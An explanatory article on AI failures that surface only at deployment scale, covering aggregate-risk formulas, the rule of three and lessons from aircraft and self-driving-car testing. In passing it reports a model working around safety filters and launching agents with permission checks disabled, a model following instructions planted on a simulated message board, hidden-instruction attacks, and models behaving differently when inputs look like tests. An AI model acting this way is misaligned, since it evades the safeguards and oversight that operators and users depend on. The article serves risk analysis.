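# AI failures that appear only at deployment scale

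## What testing one copy shows, and four things that deployment adds

Some failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems appear only at deployment scale, so developers are unlikely to find them by testing one copy of a system on a limited set of inputs. A deployed system answers far more inputs than any test contains. Many identical copies run at the same time, some of them exchange messages, and their outputs can change the world they work in. Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "Deployment" here includes both public release and use inside the developer's own organisation, where staff may use a new model before the public can.

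### From weights to a test result

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights, a very large collection of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer then freezes them for release.

A copy is one running instance of a model. A company with millions of users runs many copies, all with the same weights. Copies can still behave differently because the company can give them different instructions and filters, so a test result applies to a set of weights in a particular setting. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in fields such as biology, is for vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's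 published account of its tests on the pair, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without added instructions and 99.53% with the standing instructions of Anthropic's chat website.

A query is one input to which a model gives one response. The model generates the response one token at a time, and the software normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. Because of this randomness, the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, with no change to the model. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that any one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour.

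Testing a model once on each request can miss harmful answers that it gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. With one response per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, or about five. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A second model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes may account for part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if none were harmful. The much lower figure for Olmo, from the same judge, suggests that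 false alarms were rarer than that.

Before releasing a model, developers test it on an evaluation set, a collection of queries they choose in advance. A grader, which is a model or a rule, labels each response as a failure or not, and the result is usually a percentage. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) observes that benchmarks typically take only one to three responses per query, often at temperature zero. On such a test, a model that refuses when tested but occasionally complies gets the same score as a model that always refuses. A test is clean if the failure it looks for does not occur.

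The test sets are small compared with real use. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its new suite on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. Two outside firms probed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent it over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for another model, Claude Opus 5, describes a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts.

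Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. It received 1 billion a day in December 2024 (Digital Trends, *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*). The total has probably risen since mid-2025, because users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). At the 2025 rate, users sent as many messages in a quarter of a second as 10a Labs sent in its whole investigation. OpenAI ran a larger test before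 releasing GPT-6 Astra, simulating the model's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

### Volume, copies, contact and surroundings

Deployment adds four things to what a test of one copy contains: far more queries, identical copies, contact between agents, and effects on the surroundings.

Volume is the simplest of the four things that deployment adds. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one of every ten million responses, a test of 10,000 queries will almost certainly miss the problem, but a service that handles 2.5 billion queries a day will produce about 250 such responses daily.

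The per-query risk, the probability that a response to a query from normal use shows the failure, is the same in the test and in the service. The service answers more queries, so it has a higher aggregate risk, the probability of at least one such failure over all the queries of a deployment. Jones and colleagues stress that this matters most where a single failure can be catastrophic. Volume matters even in a developer's internal use. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters in rare cases, and in very rare cases starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. These events were less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At that rate, a test of 1,000 responses from the same traffic has less than a 10% chance of containing even one.

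Identical copies of a model make the same mistakes. If ten banks screen loan applications with the same model, and it wrongly rejects people whose surname differs between two documents, an applicant with that mismatch will be rejected by all ten. If the banks used ten different systems, at least one would probably accept the applicant.

Testers could measure this model's error rate on one copy very accurately and still not learn how many places would turn away the same person. The usual calculation doesn't help because it treats every response as an independent trial. Broadwater makes this assumption as an approximation but warns that responses in a deployed service may be correlated, which would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

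Contact between AI systems matters once they are agents, which take actions with tools over many steps. For example, a supplier's agent might wrongly tell a firm's purchasing agent that a price rise has already been approved, and the purchasing agent might repeat this to the firm's accounting agent. Because the false statement now comes from inside the firm, the accounting agent pays, even though it makes no mistakes when tested alone on ordinary invoices.

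OpenAI has begun to build tests for contact of this kind. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged in 27% of runs and never followed them. The board held prepared text and no second agent, so the test measures how one copy reacts to a message, not how a group of agents would behave as they answered one another. In internal testing, OpenAI also noticed contact between agents working for the same user in the same software, and it acknowledges that none of its measurements captures this.

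Effects on the surroundings take longer to build up. A model gives the wrong birth year for a minor composer, and users copy the year onto web pages. The next model learns from those pages, and anyone who checks its answer online finds the same wrong year.

A bigger test helps with volume, but it can't account for how the release changes the queries the system receives, because testers collect their queries before release. The four things that deployment adds can also combine in one event, as when an agent produces a false statement once in a million runs and other agents then pass it on.

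### Which failures count

A scale failure is a failure whose probability or harm can't be read off one copy's behaviour on a test set of ordinary size. "Ordinary size" means what developers commonly run, which is up to several thousand queries with one or a few responses to each. Reading off a probability means counting the failures and dividing by the number of responses. A scale failure can still be predictable. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from small evaluation sets by measuring elicitation probabilities, and these are still scale failures because a simple count would have found none.

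The words "or whose harm" also cover failures that are common in tests. If the banks' model mistakenly rejects 2% of applicants, a few thousand queries will reveal the error, but not that the same 2% can't get a loan anywhere.

The definition refers to ordinary practice, so the failures it covers change when practice does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past user conversations with newer OpenAI models and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. If every developer tested on that scale, a failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would no longer count as a scale failure. Other failures would still count. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

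A test can also mislead because its queries differ in kind from those users send, a problem that has little to do with scale. In the model used by Jones and colleagues, testers draw $m$ queries from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, and users later send $n$ queries from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$. If the two distributions differ, the test can mislead even when $m$ equals $n$. To isolate the effect of scale, Jones and colleagues assume $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$ and study the risk that remains because $n$ is far larger than $m$. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts AI incidents into classes, also lists mismatches between test and real queries separately from failures visible only at scale.

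*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than a hundred experts, gives a mismatch between test queries and real ones as one reason evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. A mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmarks from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testers could fix a mismatch by choosing better queries, without running more of them, but the one-in-ten-million medicine error would be as hard to find as before.

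A model may also respond differently when an input looks like a test, which Williams and colleagues consider one of the central limitations of current evaluations. This problem can arise with a single query to one copy.

The effects of attackers are harder to separate from those of scale, because attackers also send many queries. An adaptive attacker reads each response and changes the next attempt. OpenAI imitates this with automated attackers, and with a budget of $n$ attempts the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all $n$. The firm Gray Swan ran a related test, in which malicious instructions were hidden in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary test can easily make 15 attempts on one copy, so weaknesses of this sort don't count as failures that appear only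 at deployment scale. Failures caused by blind repetition do count. If 100,000 people each try a ready-made trick once and none of them adapts, the chance of a success grows only because there are more attempts. Jones and colleagues model misuse this way.

If an update makes a chatbot break off every reply halfway, that is not a scale failure, even if the public learns of it only after release. A single query to one copy in the finished app would have shown the bug. The testers may have missed it because they ran the model without the app around it, which is a difference in setting.

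A failure that needs a conversation of 200 messages is harder to classify, because testers can also hold long conversations and do find failures in them. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety, but it behaved appropriately in 86% of multi-turn conversations on the same subject, without added instructions. An evaluation of ordinary size was enough to expose that gap. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

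Whether this is a scale failure depends on how often such conversations take place. If one conversation in fifty runs to 200 messages, a sample of 1,000 real conversations will contain about 20 of them, and testers who missed the failure had left long conversations out. If the figure is one in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the failure counts as a scale failure because it reaches users only through volume. A tester could still write one such conversation by hand and watch the model fail. That would show that the failure exists, but its probability in use would stay unknown until someone found out how many people talk to the model for that long, and about what.

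## How a small risk per query becomes a near-certain failure

A per-query risk of one in a million sounds negligible, yet over ten million queries it makes a failure almost certain.

### The aggregate-risk formula

Suppose that a model fails on each query with probability $p$, and that the queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one response does not change the chance of failure in any other. One response is free of the failure with probability $1-p$, two in a row with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The aggregate risk $R$ is whatever probability remains:

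$$R = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A simpler form works when $p$ is small. The natural logarithm of $1-p$ is $-p - p^2/2 - \dots$, and for tiny $p$ only the first term matters. The logarithm of $(1-p)^n$ is then about $-np$, which gives

$$R \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If each of $n$ independent queries fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is approximately $1 - e^{-np}$. With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at 10 million, the largest term this approximation omits from the exponent is $np^2/2$, or 0.000005. The aggregate risk therefore depends almost entirely on the product $np$, so a one-in-a-billion failure is about as likely to occur over a billion queries as a one-in-a-million failure is over a million.

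For a per-query risk of one in a million, the formula gives these values:

| Queries | Expected number of failures ($np$) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, ten million messages arrive in under six minutes.

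The expected number of failures is the average count over many deployments of the same size. It keeps growing with volume, while the chance of at least one failure can't pass 100%. Between 10 million and a billion queries, that chance barely changes, but the expected number rises from 10 to 1,000. When the expected number is exactly one, a deployment has a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

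In a footnote, Angell and colleagues equate the chance of at least one harmful output with the expected number of harmful outputs. They consider a million queries a day, each with a risk of at least one in a million, and correctly conclude that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. But the formula they give is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon = 1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the per-query risk and $n$ is the number of queries. When the risk is exactly one in a million, the chance on the left side is 0.63, while the expected number on the right side is 1.

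The footnote's approximation holds only when $n\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one. Writing $x$ for $n\varepsilon$, the chance is $x - x^2/2 + x^3/6 - \dots$, so keeping only the first term overstates it by about 0.5% at $x = 0.01$ and 5% at $x = 0.1$. At $x = 1$ the approximation gives 1 instead of 0.63, and at $x = 10$ it gives a probability of 10. A probability of 1 would mean at least one harmful output every day, but this model would have about 134 days a year without one. None of the paper's estimates depend on the footnote, but a developer who took it literally might treat the first day without a harmful output as evidence that the risk was below one in a million.

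### How small the risk has to be

The formula also runs backwards. Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and its developer wants the chance of any failure in a year to stay below 1%. The year contains $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ queries, so the developer needs $e^{-np}$ to be at least 0.99:

$$p \le \frac{-\ln 0.99}{3.65 \times 10^{11}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-14}.$$

This is about 3 in 10^14, or one failure in 36 trillion queries. A model that fails once in a billion queries would miss the target by a factor of about 36,000 and would fail about once a day.

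A billion queries a day is a modest assumption for the largest services. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT had close to 700 million weekly users, who were already sending more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, which quotes CNBC. In September 2026, Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026) still gave a figure of about 3 billion, citing the New York Post. That is probably the 2025 number, because the audience had grown considerably by then. OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users at the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 1.2 billion by December.

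In the 2025 figures, each weekly user sent a little over four messages a day on average. If that ratio still held in December 2026, ChatGPT was receiving about 5 billion messages a day. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI found that messages per user had been growing. At 5 billion messages a day, meeting the 1% target requires a per-query risk of about one in 180 trillion.

Chat messages are only part of the traffic. Businesses and agents usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The companies report this traffic in tokens. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion API tokens a minute when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026. That is 46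 trillion tokens a day, which would be 4.6 billion requests if an average request used 10,000 tokens and 46 billion if it used 1,000. These request sizes are guesses, but any plausible size puts the number of API requests in the same range as chatbot messages or above it.

### When some queries are riskier than others

So far every query has carried the same risk, which is unrealistic. A request for a cake recipe is much less likely to produce instructions for a weapon than a request for those instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own elicitation probability $p_i$ and define the aggregate risk as

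$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where the model answers each query once. The reasoning is the same as before, except that the factors now differ. When all the $p_i$ are small, the result is close to $1-e^{-\sum p_i}$, so the sum of the individual risks takes the place of $np$. A handful of risky queries can make up most of that sum.

Small changes in wording can create such queries. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. They estimated that the open model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes 9.3 times in 10 million. For the riskiest rewording, which asks how to spread such beliefs "most potently", the estimate was 19%.

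Suppose a million people put this request to Phi-4, and ten of them use the risky wording. The other 999,990 can expect 0.93 harmful answers in total. The ten can expect 1.9, with an 88% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer. So ten people account for about two-thirds of the expected harm. The estimate for the 999,990 is less certain, because the researchers drew only 10,000 direct samples for comparison, too few to confirm a chance below one in a million. When they sampled the high-risk rewordings directly, harmful answers appeared after fewer samples, as the estimates predicted.

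The same average risk can be spread evenly across queries or concentrated in a few. In one extreme case, every query fails one time in a million. In the other, one query in a million always fails and the rest never do. Either way, a query picked at random from normal use has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so if users' queries are independent picks, a million of them have a 63% chance of including a failure. Jones and colleagues also use a second measure, behaviour frequency, which is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is zero when the risk is spread evenly and one in a million when it is concentrated.

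The difference matters when someone repeats a query. If the risk is spread evenly, a user who gets a bad answer and asks again will almost certainly get a good one. So will the developer, who may dismiss the complaint because nobody can reproduce it. Someone who wants the bad answer needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance, which would take 19 hours at ten attempts a second and might well attract attention. If the risk is concentrated, the user gets the same bad answer every time, and the developer can reproduce it immediately. A malicious user who finds the right wording succeeds on the first attempt and can share the wording with others.

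The failures also fall on different people. Take a service with a million users who each send 1,000 queries a year. Either way it will produce about 1,000 failures a year. Evenly spread, these reach about 1,000 different people, nearly all of them once. If the risk is concentrated, the failing query might be a question about the dose of a drug for a rare disease, which 100 patients each ask ten times a year. Those 100 patients receive all 1,000 wrong answers, and a patient who asks again to be sure will find the mistake confirmed. (The ten questions from one patient are no longer independent picks, so a shorter period would be more likely to pass without any failure than the formula suggests.)

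The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A developer who finds a concentrated failure can correct the fact, block the request or add an instruction that covers it. These fixes don't work for an evenly spread failure, because there is no particular query to target. The developer can instead have the model answer three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, at least two fail with probability of about $3p^2$, so a risk of one in a million falls to three in a trillion. This takes three times the computation, and at a billion queries a day it still leaves a 67% chance of at least one failure a year. Voting doesn't help with a concentrated failure, because all three answers are wrong.

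### Bad days

Failures can also depend on one another. For example, a faulty software update affects every response until someone reverses it. Suppose a service fails on one query in 1,000 on one day in 1,000, and never fails on the other days. Its average risk is again one in a million, so with a million queries a day it averages one failure a day, the same as a service whose failures are independent.

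The people running the two services would see very different patterns of failure. In the service with independent failures, 63% of days have at least one failure, and a day with more than five is rare. In the service with bad days, 99.9% of days have none, and a bad day has about 1,000. That service has a 69% chance of going a whole year without a failure, while the chance for the service with independent failures is practically zero.

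For a given average risk $p$, shared causes of this kind always make the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ too high. If the risk $P$ varies from day to day but is the same for all queries within a day, the chance of a day with no failures is the average of $(1-P)^n$. This average is never smaller than $(1-p)^n$, because the curve $(1-x)^n$ bends upwards. In the example, the chance of a day with no failures is 0.999, while $(1-p)^n$ gives 0.37. A developer who ignores dependence will therefore overestimate the chance of a failure and underestimate how many queries fail when one occurs.

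A period without failures is also weaker evidence that such a service is reliable. Someone who watched it for 100 days would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures, even though it averages one a day over the long run. Over ten years, the chance of at least one bad day is 97%.

Whether 1,000 failures in one day are worse than 1,000 spread over three years depends on the harm. A thousand wrong payments in one afternoon could leave a small bank short of cash, while one a day would be a nuisance. But clustered failures are easier to notice. A thousand failures in a day is about 42 an hour, so a provider that noticed and reversed the update within an hour would avoid most of them. Copies of a model can also share causes of failure that lie in their weights, and those last beyond a single day.

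### Turns, conversations, users and agent steps

A failure rate of "one in a million" means little unless we know whether it applies to a response, a conversation, or a user. If each response fails with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $k$ independent responses is $1-(1-p)^k$, or about $kp$ when that is small. At one in a million per response, a conversation with ten responses has a risk of one in 100,000. A user who sends 4.3 messages a day, the average implied by the 2025 ChatGPT figures, has a risk of about one in 640 over a year. Among a billion such users, about 1.6 million would get at least one failed response each year.

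Suppose one response in a million fails and each conversation has ten responses. If failures are independent, about one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure. But a model that goes wrong once may stay wrong for the rest of the conversation. If all ten responses fail together, only one conversation in a million is affected. The failure rate per response therefore determines the rate per conversation only to within a factor of ten.

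The aggregate risk does not depend on the unit, as long as the rate and the count use the same one. If 3 billion messages a day make up 300 million conversations and one conversation in a million fails, 300 conversations fail each day. Multiplying the conversation failure rate by the number of messages, an easy mistake, gives 3,000.

The choice of which queries to count matters just as much. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the $n$ queries are all attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas, so ordinary traffic isn't counted. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is an attempt to get dangerous instructions, and that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A developer could truthfully report either a 99.99% refusal rate on such attempts or one failure per billion queries. At a billion queries a day, both figures mean one successful attempt a day.

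Published usage figures don't settle which unit to use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of statistics on how people use ChatGPT, counts messages from individual accounts. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI notes that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Message counts understate the number of queries most for agents, because one instruction from a user can set off hundreds of steps. Each step is a query, since the model reads the current state of the task and produces one response. If a task takes 500 steps, with a risk of one in a million per step, the risk for the whole task is one in 2,000. Codex had over 2 million weekly users when OpenAI reported its API traffic. If each of them ran one such task a day, Codex alone would run a billion steps a day from 2 million messages.

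### Rates and occurrences

These calculations can seem to treat popularity as a fault. A service that grows tenfold produces ten times as many failures, but it also answers ten times as many questions. If each query brings a benefit $b$ and each failure does harm $H$, the expected net benefit of $n$ queries is

$$n(b-pH).$$

Volume multiplies the whole expression, so it cannot make a good deployment bad. On this view, a developer should ask whether $p$ is below $b/H$ and ignore $n$. This is a rate-based standard, which limits failures per query.

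The argument is strong for ordinary mistakes. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and it gives a dangerous answer once in ten million times. About ten people would get a dangerous answer, and the chance of at least one such answer is 99.995%. If the same people had used websites that are dangerously wrong once in a million times, about 100 would have got a dangerous answer. A rule that forbade any dangerous answer would reject both sources, even though the chatbot gives about 90 fewer people a dangerous answer. For small, repairable harms, such as a broken spreadsheet or a wrong refund, the provider can also pay for the damage out of what the service earns. The total number of failures then affects how much the provider should budget for repairs, but not whether it should run the service.

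The reasoning fails where a single occurrence is intolerable, the case that Jones and colleagues stress. If a model's answer helps someone start a pandemic, no one can repair the result, and many of the victims will never have used the model. These people have reason to care about the chance that it happens at all, which grows with $n$. An occurrence-based standard limits that chance directly by capping the aggregate risk over a stated period, as the 1% a year did above. The permitted $p$ then shrinks as the service grows, from about 3 in 10^11 at a million queries a day to 3 in 10^14 at a billion.

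Someone who thinks only the rate matters can treat a catastrophe as a failure with a very large $H$. If a query is worth one cent and the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, the highest acceptable rate is one in 10^14, which is stricter than the rate the 1% cap allows at a billion queries a day. So even on this view, a one-in-a-million risk of such a catastrophe per query is unacceptable. The remaining disagreement is about whether a catastrophe has a price at all. If it does, a service that passes the test passes it at any size, including a size at which the catastrophe is almost certain to happen. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on the chance that the catastrophe happens at all, whatever the benefits.

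An occurrence-based standard can leave the total risk high if it caps each company's risk separately. If ten companies each keep their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe just under 1%, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes one that year is close to 10%. A company could also meet the cap by splitting its service in two, without making anyone safer. The cap therefore has to cover all providers together, and someone has to divide it among them.

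A cap on the risk of catastrophe still allows some bad outputs, because most bad outputs lead to nothing. If one dangerous answer in 10,000 led to catastrophe, a service with a billion queries a day could give about 100 dangerous answers a year and keep its yearly risk of catastrophe within 1%. If one in ten did, it could give only one every ten years. Which rate is closer to the truth depends on what people do with the answers, and no test of the model's responses can measure that.

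## What a clean test can rule out

After a developer sets a limit on per-query risk, someone has to check whether the model meets it. Often the only evidence is a clean test, meaning a test with no failures, and the testers need to know how large the risk could still be.

### The rule of three

With a per-query risk of $p$, a test of $n$ independent queries comes out clean with a probability of about $e^{-np}$. A large $p$ makes a clean result unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against large values of $p$. By convention, testers rule out any $p$ that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

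$$e^{-np} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ clean tests, the failure probability $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any $n$ above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

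The 95% means that, whatever the true risk, a tester who follows the rule will state a bound that is too low at most one time in 20. The chance that a particular model's risk is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high risk was before the test.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on $p$ (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that bound, with a billion queries a day |
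|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

A limit on the yearly chance of any failure is much harder to verify. To keep that chance below 1%, a service with $N$ queries a year needs $p$ below about $0.01/N$. Setting $3/n$ equal to $0.01/N$ gives $n = 300N$, so the testers need 300 years' worth of traffic without a failure, whatever the size of the service.

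A model's risk also has to be well below the bound for the model to have a good chance of passing. If its risk is exactly 1 in 100 million, a test of 300 million queries will be clean only 5% of the time. At 1 in a billion, the test still has a 26% chance of at least one failure. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but they then need about 474 million queries to support the same bound.

The rule assumes that testers draw their queries at random from the ones users will send. A thousand answers to the same query put a bound on that query's elicitation probability but give almost no information about other queries.

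### Predicting the next million queries

The rule of three gives a limit on $p$. To predict how a service will behave, one can use Bayes' theorem, which updates a prior (how likely each value of $p$ seemed before the test) with the test result. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Multiplying the uniform prior by $(1-p)^N$, the probability of $N$ clean queries, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives an updated density of $(N+1)(1-p)^N$. The chance of no failure in the next $M$ queries is the average of $(1-p)^M$ over that density:

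$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^M (N+1)(1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{N+1}{N+M+1}.$$

If a model passes 1,000 tests without failing and then faces a million similar queries, its chance of handling them all without a failure is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1%. This assumes that all failure rates were considered equally likely before testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If all we know about a program is that it has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will survive another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and establishing an even chance of a billion hours without a failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

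These predictions depend on the prior, and the uniform prior is hard to defend. It assigns only a one-in-a-million chance to the risk being below one in a million, which is a strange thing to believe about a carefully trained model. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With the same test result, it raises the chance of a million uses without a failure from 0.1% to 3.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives such conflicts as a reason to include real information in the prior.

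Littlewood and Strigini also considered their prior of ignorance unrealistic, and they worked out how much an observer would need to know beforehand. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, and in another at 49.9%, so the 1,000 hours of testing contributed almost nothing.

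### A risk of exactly zero

Some developers may believe that their model can't produce a certain failure at all. A prior can include this belief by giving a weight $w$ to $p = 0$ and spreading the remaining $1-w$ uniformly. The chance of $M$ more clean queries then becomes

$$\frac{w + (1-w)/(N+M+1)}{w + (1-w)/(N+1)}.$$

After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next million queries are clean depends heavily on $w$:

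| Weight on $p = 0$ before the test | Chance of a clean million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

After a thousand clean tests, a developer who gave a perfect model just a 1% chance can be fairly confident that the model is perfect. This seems too easy, and it happens because the only alternative considered here is a uniform spread of failure rates, nearly all of which are high. The clean tests rule those out, so the probability shifts to a failure rate of zero.

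If the alternative to zero risk is a risk of one in a million, 1,000 clean tests barely help to tell them apart, because both would produce that result at least 99.9% of the time. A developer who starts out thinking the two equally likely moves from 50% to 50.02% in favour of zero. The chance of a clean million is then 68%, which depends almost entirely on the developer's starting opinion.

Giving weight to a failure rate of exactly zero therefore requires separate evidence. Sometimes an engineer can get it by checking what the software connects to, since a chatbot with no connection to a bank can't transfer money. A model's habit of refusing a request doesn't provide such evidence. A language model's calculation usually ends by giving every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing. That chance might be one in $10^{40}$,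 which would do no harm at any scale, but 1,000 clean tests can't distinguish it from one in a million.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same difficulty when computers began to control aircraft. The requirement they quoted most often for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the official rule left out software faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement is not extravagant, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

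Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. If the program reads ten inputs a second, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in $10^{15}$. This limit is ten times stricter than the one for a service that handles a billion queries a day and accepts a 1% yearly chance of failure.

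Fixing each failure and testing again doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 as its faults were removed. This improvement of less than fourfold required a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those left over rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come from a fresh period without failures. Retraining a language model raises the same problem, because the earlier clean tests were run on different weights.

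*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles.

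The fleets are now much larger. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since March. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years. Waymo still lacked enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, but it reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Kalra and Paddock had expected injury rates to take fewer miles to test than death rates, since 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate.

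Waymo's miles are consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that companies can't collect enough evidence by test-driving before release, because the miles came from robotaxis already on the road. The record also covers only city streets. Evidence becomes outdated as it accumulates, too. Kalra and Paddock note that a company will probably improve its cars during years of testing and will then need more miles to show that the changed cars are safe.

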